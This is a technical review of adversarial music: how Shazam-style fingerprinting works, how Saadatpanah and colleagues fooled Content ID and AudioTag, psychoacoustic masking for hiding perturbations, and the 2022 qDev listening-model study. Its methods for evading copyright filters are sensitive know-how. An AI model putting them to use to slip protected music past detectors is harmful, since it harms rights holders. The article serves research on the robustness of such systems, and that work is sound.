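# Perception-aware adversarial music

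## Adversarial music, copyright detectors and the older limits on audible change

Adversarial music is a recording altered so that an automatic detector misidentifies it while listeners still hear the original song. Most of these detectors are copyright filters such as Content ID, which YouTube uses to find protected songs in uploaded videos. Researchers call the added signal a perturbation. An optimisation program can test each perturbation by running the detector, but it tries thousands of small changes, too many to play each one to a panel of listeners. Every method therefore needs a measure that a computer can calculate to approximate listeners' judgments. Perception-aware methods use a regression model fitted to people's ratings of how different altered clips sound. Older methods use either the size of the perturbation or a fixed model of hearing, and both remain in use.

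### How a detector recognises a song

Companies rarely publish how their detectors work, because a lot of money depends on them. *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2019) cites a 2018 Google account that Content ID had cost more than $100 million and had brought copyright holders more than $3 billion. The best-known public design is the algorithm behind Shazam, a phone app that names a song from a short recording. Shazam's developers described the algorithm in 2003.

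The algorithm starts by cutting the recording into short overlapping windows and measuring the energy at each frequency in each window. The result is a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness showing energy. The algorithm keeps only the peaks, the points brighter than everything around them, because they take up little space in a database and tend to survive background noise and poor loudspeakers. According to the University of Maryland's *Attacks on copyright systems*, a web summary of the 2019 work, the algorithm then joins nearby peaks into pairs and turns each pair into a short code called a hash. The hash depends only on the pair's two frequencies and the time between them, so it is the same wherever in the song the clip starts.

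Together the hashes form the song's audio fingerprint. To identify an upload, the detector computes the upload's hashes and looks them up in a database of hashes from known songs. If enough of them match one song, the detector reports that song. The developers choose how many matches are enough, and they have to be stricter for a copyright filter than for a phone app that identifies songs on the radio. A wrong guess by the app does no harm, but nearly everything uploaded to a video site is unprotected, so a filter that acted on weak matches would block innocent users. Saadatpanah and colleagues give this as one reason copyright filters are easy to attack. Another is that uploaders send files straight to the server, so the perturbation doesn't have to survive being played in a room and recorded by a microphone. An altered stop sign, by contrast, has to fool a camera at any angle and in any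 light.

### Rewriting the fingerprint as a neural network

Researchers usually design a perturbation by following a gradient, which gives the direction to nudge each sample of the recording so that the detector's output moves the desired way. This requires a detector made of smooth operations whose internals they can see. They can't see inside AudioTag, a free online music-recognition service, or Content ID, and a hand-designed procedure like peak-picking does not look much like a neural network. To deal with both problems, Saadatpanah and colleagues built a surrogate detector to stand in for the ones they couldn't inspect, and wrote Shazam's steps as layers of a small network.

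The first layer smooths the waveform. Another computes the spectrogram, $\phi(x)$, for a recording $x$. A convolutional layer can do this because a Fourier transform is a weighted sum with fixed weights. A max-pooling layer then replaces each point of the spectrogram with the largest value in its neighbourhood. The points whose values stay the same are the peaks. The result, $\psi(x)$, is a map with ones at the peaks and zeros elsewhere. The network uses this map as the fingerprint, without the pairing in Shazam's full scheme.

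An attack also needs a number for how well two fingerprints match. Counting the peaks that two recordings share would do, but a count moves in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the researchers weighted each shared peak by its height in the spectrogram:

$$J(x, y) = |\phi(x)\cdot\psi(x)\cdot\psi(y)|$$

Driving this number down against their own network was easy. They could remove 90% of the hashes, or even 99%, with perturbations that they describe as unnoticeable. The success was brittle, though, because shifting a peak by a single pixel of the spectrogram is enough to lower $J$, and a different detector with slightly different windows may not register a shift of one pixel at all. For attacks on outside systems they therefore wrote a stricter loss, which falls only when the altered recording has no peak anywhere near the old one. The problem they solved was

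$$\min_{\delta}\; J(x+\delta,\, x) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ is a ceiling on its largest single sample.

The researchers tested the attack on AudioTag and Content ID, using 30-second fragments of two chart songs. Both services recognised the untouched fragments and missed the altered ones, but the perturbations had to be larger than those that had worked against the surrogate. Content ID was much harder to fool, needing perturbations with a largest sample of 0.10, against 0.03 for AudioTag, on a scale where the whole signal spans 0 to 1. The researchers describe the changes in the Content ID versions as quite noticeable, though the songs are still immediately recognisable. Random noise could also defeat both services, but it had to be about four times as large as the adversarial perturbations for AudioTag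 and three times as large for Content ID. This is evidence that the attack exploited something about how fingerprinting works and did not just mask the music.

It is less clear how audible the AudioTag perturbations were. The preprint describes them as not easily noticeable, but the abstract of the conference version, *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020), describes the perturbations for both services as audible, though significantly smaller than random noise. The preprint reports no listening test that could settle the question. The researchers say that none of them is an expert in audio and that less perceptible perturbations should be possible, a suggestion the later perception-aware attack took up. The 2019 results come from a small sample of two songs and describe two services as they stood that year (the researchers notified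 the affected parties before publishing).

### Size as a stand-in for hearing

The ceiling $\epsilon$ in that attack is a limit on an Lp norm, a measure of size that research on altered images had made standard. In its textbook form, the problem is to find the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong output:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \ne f(x), \qquad \|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

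Here $f$ is the detector and $\delta_i$ are the samples of the perturbation. With $p=2$ the norm is the square root of the total energy. As $p$ grows the largest sample dominates, and the L-infinity norm is the magnitude of that sample. Saadatpanah and colleagues instead capped the norm and minimised the match. Both approaches assume that a perturbation with a smaller norm is less audible.

Audio engineers often quote the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as well, which compares the power of the original with that of the perturbation:

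$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_x}{P_\delta} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}\ \text{dB}$$

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. As the right-hand side shows, SNR measures the perturbation's L2 norm relative to the loudness of the song, so it has the same flaws as the L2 norm.

A change in volume shows what is wrong with measuring audible change by L2 norm or SNR. Adding to a song a copy of itself at a tenth of the amplitude, so that $\delta = 0.1x$, makes it 0.8 dB louder, which hardly anyone would notice, and gives an SNR of 20 dB. White noise with the same L2 norm also gives 20 dB, but the listener hears a steady hiss. Doubling the song's amplitude, so that $\delta = x$, lowers the SNR to 0 dB. By this measure the perturbation is as powerful as the music, yet the listener hears the same performance, only louder. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep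 Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, give a related example for squared error, the squared L2 norm averaged over samples. A delay of a few milliseconds can make the error between two copies of a sentence very large while the sentence stays just as intelligible.

Norms also allow some small perturbations that people can plainly hear. The L-infinity norm limits the largest change to any sample, which encourages an optimiser to spread a little noise evenly over the whole clip, including quiet stretches where nothing masks it. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) played clips from an earlier speech recognition attack that used this norm to people recruited online. Listeners reported background noise in 66% of cases, compared with 19% for unaltered speech.

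Different norms can rank the same perturbations differently. To remove 99% of the hashes from their own surrogate, Saadatpanah and colleagues needed a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.038 and an L2 norm of 0.006. For AudioTag the figures were 0.03 and 0.02, so the perturbation was smaller by the L-infinity norm but more than three times as large by the L2 norm. (These L2 values must be averages over the samples, because an unaveraged L2 norm is never smaller than the L-infinity norm.) They also tried a "remix" version of the attack, which pulled the song's peaks towards those of a different piece of music. Against Content ID, its L2 norm was slightly higher than the ordinary version's, 0.08 against 0.07, but the researchers thought it sounded more natural.

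### Masking: hiding the perturbation under the music

Hearing research provides a better-founded limit. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking, which MP3 compression has long used to choose which parts of a recording to discard. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used masking to hide an attack, adding sound where the recording should make it inaudible. Qin and colleagues soon published a variant with the full calculation. Both groups were trying to make speech recognisers transcribe sentences that nobody had spoken, but the hearing model can be applied to any recording, including music.

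The calculation produces a masking threshold for every frequency in each short stretch of time. An added sound below that threshold should be inaudible. Qin and colleagues start with a spectrogram whose windows last 128 milliseconds and begin every 32 milliseconds. Playback volume can't be determined from a digital file, so they shift all the levels until the loudest frequency in a window is at 96 dB.

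They next look for maskers, the components loud enough to hide other sounds. A masker must be a local peak in the spectrum, the loudest component within half a Bark, and louder than the threshold in quiet. The Bark is a frequency unit based on the ear's resolution, and 24 Barks cover the range from 20 Hz to 16 kHz. The threshold in quiet is the faintest level audible at a given frequency in a silent room. A standard formula puts it at about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, where the ear is most sensitive.

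Each masker then has its own masking threshold, the level below which it hides other sounds. This threshold peaks at the masker's own frequency, a few decibels below the masker's level. It drops by 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies. Towards higher ones it drops more gently, and the louder the masker, the gentler the slope. For a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, Qin and colleagues' formulas put the threshold at about 52 dB at the tone itself, 32 dB one Bark above and 25 dB one Bark below. In silence the ear could pick up a 3 dB sound at 1,000 Hz, so the tone hides sounds that would otherwise be easily heard. Adding the powers of all the maskers' thresholds and of the threshold in quiet gives the overall threshold $\theta_x(k)$ at each frequency $k$.

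To use the threshold in an attack, Qin and colleagues add a penalty to the quantity that the optimiser minimises:

$$\ell(x,\delta) = \ell_{net}(x+\delta) + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max\{\bar p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\}$$

The term $\ell_{net}$ is small when the recogniser makes the intended mistake. In the other term, $\bar p_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's level at frequency $k$ and $K$ is the number of frequencies. A perturbation that stays under the threshold adds no penalty, however much energy it carries, while one that rises 5 dB above it at some frequency is penalised for those 5 dB. The weight $\alpha$ increases while the attack is working and decreases when it fails. Minimising both terms from scratch proved difficult, so the attack first finds a small perturbation with the older norm-based method, then replaces the limit on the norm with the masking penalty.

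Schönherr and colleagues scale every update to the perturbation instead of adding a penalty term. The scaling depends on the headroom, which is the gap between the threshold and the current perturbation at each time and frequency. The perturbation stops growing where the headroom has run out. Because the strict thresholds left little room for changes, a tolerance $\lambda$ lets the perturbation exceed them by a set number of decibels. In one comparison on speech, the recogniser got 1.4% of the words in the attacker's sentence wrong when no thresholds were used. With thresholds and a 20 dB tolerance it got 64% wrong, and aligning the old and new sentences better in time reduced this to 36%. At every setting, perturbations exceeded the thresholds by less in music than in speech, and Schönherr and colleagues recommend hiding attacks in music or birdsong.

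The hearing model handles volume changes better than a norm does, but above the masking threshold it cannot distinguish a louder song from a damaged one. Raising the volume of the 60 dB tone by a tenth adds a 40 dB copy, which is well below the 52 dB threshold and incurs no penalty. Doubling the volume adds a 60 dB copy, which exceeds the threshold by 8 dB. A listener would notice this, so the model is right to penalize it, but a burst of static 8 dB over the threshold would receive the same penalty. Masking models predict whether an added sound is hidden. Above the threshold, they measure only how far the sound exceeds it in decibels, not whether it changes the melody, blurs the beat or merely brightens the guitar.

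Other simplifications matter too. Sounds that the model places below the threshold in quiet can become audible if someone plays the file much louder than the model assumes. Qin and colleagues also leave out temporal masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones just before and after it. The thresholds describe an average listener, though some people have trained their hearing.

### Masking in recent work

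Researchers still use masking, but they have had to tighten it. Schwarzer and colleagues attacked speech denoisers, neural networks that strip background noise from a voice. They added temporal masking to the model and lowered every threshold by 12 dB because people had still heard both earlier groups' perturbations. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers took an ABX test, in which the listener hears clips A and B and then says which of them clip X is. They were right 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using a conservative statistical test, Schwarzer and colleagues found no significant difference from chance, but they admit that a less conservative test might find one, and some listeners did much better than others. With 15 people and 12 pairs of clips, the result is encouraging for an attacker but does not prove that the perturbations are inaudible. When Schwarzer and colleagues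 loosened the margin to 6 dB for a harder attack that had to survive the echoes of a simulated room, a slight crackle became audible.

*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann, 2025) also uses masking but reports no listening test. It combines a masking gate, which shapes the perturbation, with a ceiling on the L2 norm, which limits its energy. Makarov and colleagues judged audibility only with computed scores, including POLQA, an algorithm that predicts how people would rate speech quality. With the energy ceiling held fixed, the predicted quality for one enhancement model was 3.14 at a masking tolerance of 20 dB but only 2.58 at a tolerance of zero, the setting that was supposed to hide the perturbation best. Schönherr and colleagues had found something similar in 2018, when SNR was best at 20 dB of tolerance and lower at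 zero. They noted that strict settings need more rounds of optimisation and that each round can add noise. That explanation doesn't fit the 2025 result, because Makarov and colleagues ran the same number of rounds throughout. Without a listening test, it is also unclear whether people would hear the POLQA difference.

The most recent example for music is *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026). Its perturbations leave the verdict of an AI-generated-song detector unchanged but alter the heat map that is supposed to show which parts of the song led to it. The penalty resembles Qin and colleagues', with the overshoot squared and the threshold computed once from the clean song. Again there was no listening test, only six computed quality measures, and their results conflict. On one of the three detectors, a rival attack without masking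 scored better than the masked one on ViSQOL, a speech-and-audio measure (4.48 to 4.15), but worse on CDPAM, a neural network trained to predict similarity between sounds (0.925 to 0.981).

When Kitłowski and colleagues compared songs, the heat maps for dense, bright recordings such as rock and electronic music were the easiest to disturb, and those for classical and acoustic pieces with silences and wide swings in loudness were the hardest. This fits the masking account, since dense guitars mask far more than a solo flute does, although the paper reports only an association. The results of any listening study of adversarial music will therefore depend a good deal on which music it plays.

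### What to ask a listener

When two computed measures disagree, people have to decide, and their decision depends on what they are asked. Listeners can be asked at least four different questions, including whether they hear any difference between two clips, how similar the clips are, how annoying the change is, and how good a single clip sounds.

Listeners can judge whether a change is detectable, how annoying it is, how similar two clips sound, or how good a clip sounds, and these judgements can differ. Everyone can hear when a song's volume is doubled, yet most people would call the two clips very similar and neither of them bad. A soft tick every few seconds leaves a piano piece almost unchanged but may still be very annoying. The remix attack could produce a clip that sounds good but not much like the original, while a faithful copy of a scratchy old recording is very similar to it but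 scores badly for quality. Perceived deviation, the central quantity in the perception-aware studies, is a measure of similarity. It is listeners' rating of how different an altered clip sounds from its original, and qDev is a 2022 model's prediction of it on a scale from 0 to 5.

Qin and colleagues show how much the wording of a question alone can change a result. They recruited 80 people online and asked each of them one of three questions about the same set of masked speech clips. Listeners who were asked whether a single clip contained any background noise said yes for 23% of the masked clips and 19% of the clean ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who heard a clean clip and its masked version and were asked which sounded more natural picked the clean one 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Those who were asked whether two clips were identical said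 yes for 76% of the clean-and-masked pairs and 85% of the pairs that really were identical. The paper's title calls the clips "imperceptible", which fits the answers to the first question, but people could often tell the difference when they had the original for comparison.

Whether listeners report noise in a clip also depends on the other clips they hear. In a further study that included much noisier perturbations, the share of clean clips in which people reported noise dropped from 19% to 6%. Qin and colleagues believe that hearing obvious noise made the clean speech seem cleaner.

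Schönherr and colleagues also found that altered speech can sound damaged even when people understand it as well as the original. In one test, 22 listeners typed out what they heard, and their error rate was 12.6% for both original and altered speech. In another, 30 listeners rated clips in a MUSHRA test, a standard procedure for comparing versions of a recording. Each listener hears the original, then rates a set of versions, in no announced order, from 0 (bad) to 100 (excellent). The set includes an unlabelled copy of the original, which careful listeners should rate near 100, and a deliberately poor version called the anchor, which here was an attack without masking. The researchers excluded three listeners who failed these checks. The masked versions scored clearly higher than the anchor but normally lower than the original, and they frequently came close to the original only for one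 recording of birdsong.

A rating scale like MUSHRA's measures both the size and direction of a difference. But two listeners can give the same difference different scores, and, as the 19% and 6% show, their judgements depend on what else is in the session. In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), the listener hears a reference and two other clips and must say which of the two is closer to the reference. Listeners don't need to agree on what a score means, and chance performance is known to be 50%. However, a single answer gives only an order, and comparing every pair among ten clips takes 45 trials, while rating them takes ten.

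### Scoring a prediction against the ratings

Three measures are commonly used to evaluate how well a model predicts listeners' ratings of clips. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, so zero is perfect. Pearson correlation measures how closely the predictions follow a straight line when plotted against the ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on the order of the values. Suppose listeners give four clips average deviation ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three models predict these ratings.

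| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 | MSE | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | | |
| Model A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model C | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 5 | 1.26 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Model A rates every clip one point too high, but neither correlation reflects this error. Model B has the smallest error but ranks the last two clips in the wrong order. Model C ranks every clip correctly but spaces its predictions badly, and its MSE is slightly worse than the 1.25 obtained by answering 2.5 for every clip. Comparing against a constant answer like this is useful whenever a study reports an MSE, because a small error may only mean that the ratings were close together.

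Which score matters depends on how the model is used. A model that chooses the least altered of several versions of a song only has to rank them correctly, so Model A or C would do. Keeping a perturbation under a fixed limit, such as a deviation of 2, requires the predicted deviations to be accurate, and Model A would reject a clip that listeners rated at 1.5.

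## The 2022 listening study and the regression model built from it

Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Perception-Aware Attack*, treated human hearing as a black box and learned its behaviour from examples. They played people an original clip and an altered version of it, in pairs, and asked how different the two sounded. They fitted a regression model that predicts this rating from four measurements of the pair. The predicted rating is called the quantified deviation, or qDev. Duan and colleagues presented the work at CCS, a computer security conference, and believe it was the first systematic attempt to build listeners' judgments into the design of an audio attack.

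### The clips and the listeners

The researchers found no public collection of altered music, so they made 60 pairs of clips from pop, hip-hop, rock, jazz, classical, R&B, country and disco songs. Each clip lasted five seconds, which let listeners concentrate on small changes. The files were mono with 16,000 samples per second, which excludes frequencies above 8,000 Hz, so the music sounded somewhat duller than it would on a streaming service.

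The researchers altered the originals in two main ways. One was to add noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0, 5, 10 or 15 dB. Some of the noise was white, with equal power at all frequencies, and some was coloured, with its power concentrated at certain frequencies. It came in bursts of random length that together filled less than half of the clip. The other was to add musical notes of varying length and instrument, drawn at random from the 88 pitches of a piano (27.5 to 4,186 Hz).

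The researchers wanted slight or moderate changes so that listeners wouldn't find the clips too noisy. They included noise because earlier attacks, such as Saadatpanah and colleagues', produce perturbations that sound like noise, and a model fitted without noisy clips would probably be inaccurate on them. A later check supported this, as refitting the model on only the clips with added notes made its errors on new clips several times larger.

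The listeners were 35 unpaid student volunteers aged 20 to 35, none of them music experts. They all used the same earphones and started at the same volume. Each listener rated every pair, for 2,100 ratings in all. Because they had the original and could replay clips as often as they liked, they were in a much better position to notice a change than someone who hears an altered song in a video.

### What the scale asks

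The listeners rated each pair from 0 to 5, using these descriptions:

| Rating | Description |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Perfect quality, imperceptible noise |
| 1–2 | Good quality, quiet noise |
| 2–3 | Noticeable, slight noise |
| 3–4 | Noticeable and noisy |
| 4–5 | Very noisy |

Duan and colleagues explained that, in the middle of the scale, a rating between 1 and 2 meant a listener could find the change only after playing part of the clip many times. A rating between 2 and 3 meant the change was noticeable but the clip was not noisy.

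Up to about 3, the scale measures how easily the listener notices a change, and above 3 it measures how noisy the clip is. Louder hiss is both easier to notice and noisier, but added notes can be obvious without being noisy. If a trumpet joins in halfway through a piano piece, everyone notices at once and the clip sounds very different from the original, but nobody would call it noisy. The description for 2 to 3 fits best, so a listener who follows the wording has no reason to rate the clip higher, even though an equally obvious burst of static could get a 5.

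The researchers later used the model to compare attacks that add instruments with attacks that add noise. The word "noise" in the scale could account for part of any advantage for the instruments. This wording also means that perceived deviation, as this study measured it, is not purely a judgment of similarity.

The researchers don't mention including any pairs of identical clips, which would have shown how people rate no change. That rating is not necessarily zero, since listeners in Qin and colleagues' speech test failed to call 15% of the identical pairs identical.

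Listeners gave each pair a range of ratings, with some far from the rest. Across the 60 pairs, the ratings covered the scale from 0 to 5 fairly evenly. The researchers fitted the regression model to each pair's average rating.

### Four measurements of a pair

Duan and colleagues took their features from earlier work on audio engineering, including systems that score karaoke singers. To compare two clips on a feature, a program cuts both into short frames, for example of 16 milliseconds, which gives about 310 frames in five seconds. It calculates a value for each frame, lines up the two sequences, and averages the differences at each point into one number.

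| Feature | What the program compares | Type of average |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | The fundamental frequency in each frame | Non-linear |
| Rhythm | How unevenly the two pitch sequences line up in time | Non-linear |
| Timbre | The shape of the spectrum in each frame | Linear |
| Loudness | The logarithm of each frame's energy | Linear |

A musical note consists of a fundamental frequency and harmonics, which are multiples of it. The program estimates the fundamental by finding the frequency whose multiples best match the spectrum. Timbre is the quality that makes a flute and a violin sound different on the same note, and it depends largely on how strong each harmonic is. The program describes timbre with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a standard set of numbers that summarise the broad shape of the spectrum on a frequency scale resembling the ear's.

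The loudness feature is close to a frame-by-frame version of SNR. If a frame of music has energy $E_x$ and the perturbation adds energy $E_\delta$ to it, the logarithm changes by

$$\log(E_x + E_\delta) - \log E_x = \log\left(1 + \frac{E_\delta}{E_x}\right)$$

so the same burst of noise counts for more in a quiet passage than in a loud one. An ordinary norm gives the burst the same size wherever it falls.

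Duan and colleagues tried the features on two seconds of "Boom Boom Pow" that Saadatpanah and colleagues' attack had altered. The waveform had barely changed, as expected from the limit on the norm. The spectrum had changed more, because the attack had suppressed the third harmonic, and the pitch estimates clearly differed from the original's. Duan and colleagues argue from this example that a limit on the norm controls loudness but does not constrain the other three features.

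### Lining up two clips in time

If two melodies sound the same but one runs a frame late, a program that compares them frame by frame will compare the end of one note with the start of the next and report large differences. Dynamic time warping solves this because it can match a frame in one clip to an earlier or later frame in the other. Sakoe and Chiba (1978), in *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition*, refined the technique for speech, where people say the same word at different speeds.

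AudioLabs' teaching notebook *Dynamic Time Warping (DTW)* defines an alignment as a path of matched frames. The path must start with the first frame of both clips and end with the last frame of both. Each step moves forward by one frame in the first clip, the second, or both, so the path never goes backwards or skips a frame. The program looks for the path with the smallest sum of differences between matched frames.

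Checking every possible path would take far too long, but there is a shortcut. Let $c_{i,j}$ be the difference between frame $i$ of the first clip and frame $j$ of the second, and let $T_{i,j}$ be the cost of the cheapest path from the start to that match. The path must have come from one of three neighbouring matches, so

$$T_{i,j} = c_{i,j} + \min(T_{i-1,j-1},\; T_{i-1,j},\; T_{i,j-1})$$

and the program can fill in a table of these costs one cell at a time.

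Take an original whose four frames have the pitches C, C, E and G, or 0, 0, 4 and 7 when counted in semitones above C. In the altered version the E comes a frame early and the last note is a semitone sharp, which gives C, E, E and G sharp, or 0, 4, 4 and 8. Comparing the frames in order gives differences of 0, 4, 0 and 1, a total of 5, and most of this comes from the early E. Time warping gives the following table of cheapest costs, with the original's frames down the side and the altered version's along the top:

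| | C (0) | E (4) | E (4) | G♯ (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C (0)** | **0** | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| **C (0)** | **0** | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| **E (4)** | 4 | **0** | **0** | 4 |
| **G (7)** | 11 | 3 | 3 | **1** |

The bottom right cell gives the total difference, which is 1. The bold cells show the path, which matches both of the original's Cs with the single C in the altered version, the original's E with both Es in the altered version, and G with G sharp. The differences along the path are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the pitch deviation now reflects only the sharp note.

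If both versions had the same timing, the path would run straight down the diagonal. The early E bends it, so the best straight line through its five points misses each of them by between a third and two thirds of a frame. Duan and colleagues use these errors as the rhythm deviation.

A clip played evenly 10% faster would still give an almost straight path, only with a different slope, so the feature responds to uneven timing and hardly at all to tempo. The feature is also somewhat arbitrary, because two sequences often have several equally good paths, as Mueller (2007) points out. During a long held note, many paths can fit equally well, and the rhythm deviation then depends on how the software chooses among them.

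Another reason the name "rhythm" is slightly misleading in this study is that the researchers only added sounds, so the original notes stayed where they were. The path could bend only where an added sound had changed the pitch estimates.

### One number for each feature

The program then combines hundreds of differences into a single number. For timbre and loudness it takes a linear average. For pitch and rhythm, Duan and colleagues chose a non-linear average, following earlier work on singing and on telephone quality. They don't give the formula, but such averages are usually meant to make a few large differences count for more than the same total spread over many frames. If four frames differ by 0, 0, 0 and 4, the linear average is 1, while the root mean square, one kind of non-linear average, is 2. If all four differ by 1, both averages are 1.

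The four numbers together are the feature deviation vector. Pitch and rhythm deviations usually fall between 0 and 50, and timbre and loudness deviations between zero and tens of thousands. The researchers give two examples, one with an added instrument playing the song's own notes and one with random noise:

| Added sound | Pitch | Rhythm | Timbre | Loudness | qDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 0 | 0.85 | 25,320 | 2,873 | 2.23 |
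| Noise | 0.90 | 7.24 | 19,521 | 1,988 | 3.86 |

The instrument changed the loudness and timbre more than the noise did, but its qDev is much lower. A measure based only on loudness would have given the instrument the higher score.

### Choosing a regression model

The researchers tried five models for predicting the ratings from the four deviations, looking for the one with the smallest mean squared error (MSE). The square root of the MSE is roughly the typical error in points on the rating scale.

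| Model | MSE | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.1541 | 0.39 |
| Support vector regression | 0.8558 | 0.93 |
| Linear regression | 1.2351 | 1.11 |
| Bayesian ridge | 1.2628 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 1.6572 | 1.29 |

If the average ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 5, predicting 2.5 for every pair would give an MSE of about 2.1. The MSE of linear regression, which predicts the rating as a weighted sum of the four deviations, is around 40% lower than this, and that of the random forest is around 93% lower.

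Duan and colleagues take the gap as a sign that human perception is complicated. That may be true, but some of the weaker results have simpler possible explanations. Bayesian ridge is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, so it was unlikely to do much better than plain linear regression. Logistic regression normally predicts categories, and the researchers don't explain how they applied it to ratings between 0 and 5. Support vector regression usually works badly when some inputs run to 50 and others to tens of thousands, unless someone rescales them first, and the researchers don't mention rescaling. A random forest doesn't need rescaling, because each split only compares one feature with a threshold.

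### How a random forest predicts a rating

A random forest is a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. *Decision Trees*, part of the manual for the software library scikit-learn, explains how a program chooses them. The program tries every feature and threshold, and keeps the split that leaves the ratings within each group closest to the group's average. It then splits the groups again until it reaches a stopping point. The final groups are called leaves, and the tree's prediction for a new pair is the average rating in the leaf where the pair ends up.

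Suppose four training pairs have loudness deviations of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 4,000, and listeners gave them average ratings of 1.0, 1.4, 3.2 and 3.6. The best single split is at 2,000, so the model predicts 1.2 for any pair below it and 3.4 for any pair above it. A new pair at 1,990 therefore gets 1.2, while pairs at 2,010 and 50,000 both get 3.4.

A single tree is crude and depends heavily on its training examples. A forest averages the predictions of many trees, each trained on a random selection of the examples and features. The averaged prediction still changes in steps, though they are smaller and more numerous. Between steps it is flat, so a tiny change to the perturbation usually doesn't change qDev and the gradient is zero, while at a step the gradient doesn't exist. The feature calculations can also introduce jumps, because the pitch estimate can switch abruptly from one frequency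 to another. An optimiser therefore can't reduce qDev by following its gradient, as it can with a norm.

Since every leaf holds an average of training ratings, and the forest averages the leaves, each prediction is a weighted average of ratings that listeners gave to the training pairs:

$$\text{qDev}(d) = \sum_{i} w_i(d)\, \bar r_i, \qquad w_i(d) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i(d) = 1$$

Here $d$ is the new pair's feature deviation vector and $\bar r_i$ is the average rating of training pair $i$. The weight $w_i(d)$ is large when the new pair often lands in the same leaf as pair $i$. qDev therefore always lies between the lowest and highest average ratings in the training data. A clip compared with itself has four deviations of zero, but it can get a qDev of zero only if all 35 listeners rated the same training pair zero.

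Practitioners say that tree models cannot extrapolate. Olivier (2018), in *Difference between linear model and tree-based regressor*, a reply on scikit-learn's mailing list, notes that this can be an advantage, since a tree will never recommend something with 6 stars out of 5. For the same reason, qDev always stays on the listeners' scale. The disadvantage is that the forest gives kinds of alteration the listeners never rated the ratings of the training pairs most similar on the four features, with no warning that the match is poor.

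Duan and colleagues use a louder song to argue against norms, but neither of their two methods of altering clips changes the volume alone. The forest's prediction for a louder copy of a song would therefore be based on clips in which added noise or notes caused an equally large loudness deviation. It might well predict that listeners would dislike the louder copy. The researchers don't report testing this.

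### Agreement with the listeners

Duan and colleagues compared qDev with the older measures by calculating each one's Spearman correlation with the ratings. The correlation was 0.9608 for qDev, 0.3909 for the L2 norm, 0.0893 for the L-infinity norm, and 0.0134 for SNR. If SNR had been useful, its correlation would have been strongly negative, because it falls as the perturbation gets louder.

The figure for SNR is surprisingly bad. The researchers added noise at four levels between 0 and 15 dB, and listeners very likely found the 0 dB noise worse than the 15 dB noise. The figure is probably bad because it pools clips with added noise and clips with added notes. If loud notes bothered people less than much quieter noise, pooling could hide the correlation even if SNR ranked the noise clips well. The researchers don't give separate correlations for noise and notes, so their result is good evidence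 that SNR can't compare noise with added notes, but little evidence on whether it can compare different levels of noise.

The sample is also small, at 60 pairs. A measure unrelated to the ratings could easily show a correlation of 0.2 in either direction by chance, so the figures for SNR and the L-infinity norm can't be distinguished from each other or from zero. The L2 norm's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.6. None of these comes near 0.96, but the comparison favors qDev because the researchers fitted it to listeners' ratings, whereas the norms and SNR weren't fitted to anything.

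Duan and colleagues also removed one feature at a time and refitted the forest to see which mattered most.

| Feature removed | MSE | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1541 | |
| Rhythm | 0.1581 | 3% |
| Timbre | 0.1889 | 23% |
| Pitch | 0.1891 | 23% |
| Loudness | 0.3539 | 130% |

Loudness matters far more than any other feature. This is compatible with the argument against norms, even though loudness is the feature most closely related to them, because the loudness feature compares the perturbation with the music frame by frame, while the L2 norm ignores the music.

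The researchers conclude that all four features contribute, but the evidence for rhythm is weak. Retraining the forest with a different random selection of examples might alone produce a difference of 0.004. However, removing one feature at a time can make a useful feature look useless. Added noise disturbs all four features at once, so when rhythm is removed, pitch can provide much of the same information.

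### Training error or test error

Duan and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the MSE of 0.1541 was measured on the clips used to train the model or on other clips. They first describe all five MSEs as errors "during testing". Later, when they try the model on new clips, they call 0.1541 "the training MSE" and refer to the other four figures in the same way. The difference matters because a model can do well on the examples it learned from and badly on new ones.

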